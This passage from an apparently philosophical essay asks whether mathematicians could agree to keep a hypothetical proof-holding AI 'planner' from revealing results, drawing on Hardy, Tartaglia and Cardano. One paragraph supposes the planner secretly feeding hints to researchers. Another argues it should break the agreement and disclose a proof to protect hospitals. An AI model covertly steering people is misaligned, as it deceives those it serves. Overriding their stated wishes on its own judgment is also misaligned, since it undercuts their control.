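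Suppose 10,000 number theorists ask the planner not to tell them any proof they don't already know. This agreement to keep AI out would preserve real effort, because nobody could look up the answer when stuck. It would also preserve complex novelty. If Tao is right that struggling with a problem changes the mathematician, the number theorists would also learn more than they would by reading the planner's proofs.

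The consequence of a mathematician's work depends on what the planner has already done. If the planner has a proof in a sealed archive, a mathematician who finds one is repeating a discovery, though she is still the first to explain it to other people. Mathematicians would do better to ask the planner not to work on their problems at all. She could then be the first to prove her theorem, even if she knew the planner could have done it in an afternoon.

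Her self-steering would be high as long as the planner didn't intervene. If it secretly gave hints until everyone who had worked for ten years succeeded, her success would be guaranteed and would no longer depend on her effort.

The mathematicians can consent for themselves but not for everyone who might need the theorem. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, and by the late 1970s cryptographers were building ciphers on it. If a hidden proof showed that the ciphers protecting hospitals were weak, the planner would have to warn the hospitals. It might be able to keep the proof hidden while warning them, but if not, it should reveal it. Students who would rather read the proofs than rediscover them should also be free to do so, perhaps if they promise not to tell the others.

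People do break promises like that. In 1539 Niccolò Tartaglia told Gerolamo Cardano how to solve certain cubic equations, after Cardano had sworn to keep the method secret. Cardano later learned that another mathematician had found it first, felt free of his oath, and published it in 1545. If each of 10,000 people had a one in 1,000 chance of giving away a particular answer in a given year, the chance that nobody did would be about one in 22,000. For a group of 100, it would be about 90 per cent. The mathematicians should therefore make their agreements in small groups, or expect that an answer will sometimes get out and they will have to move on to another problem.
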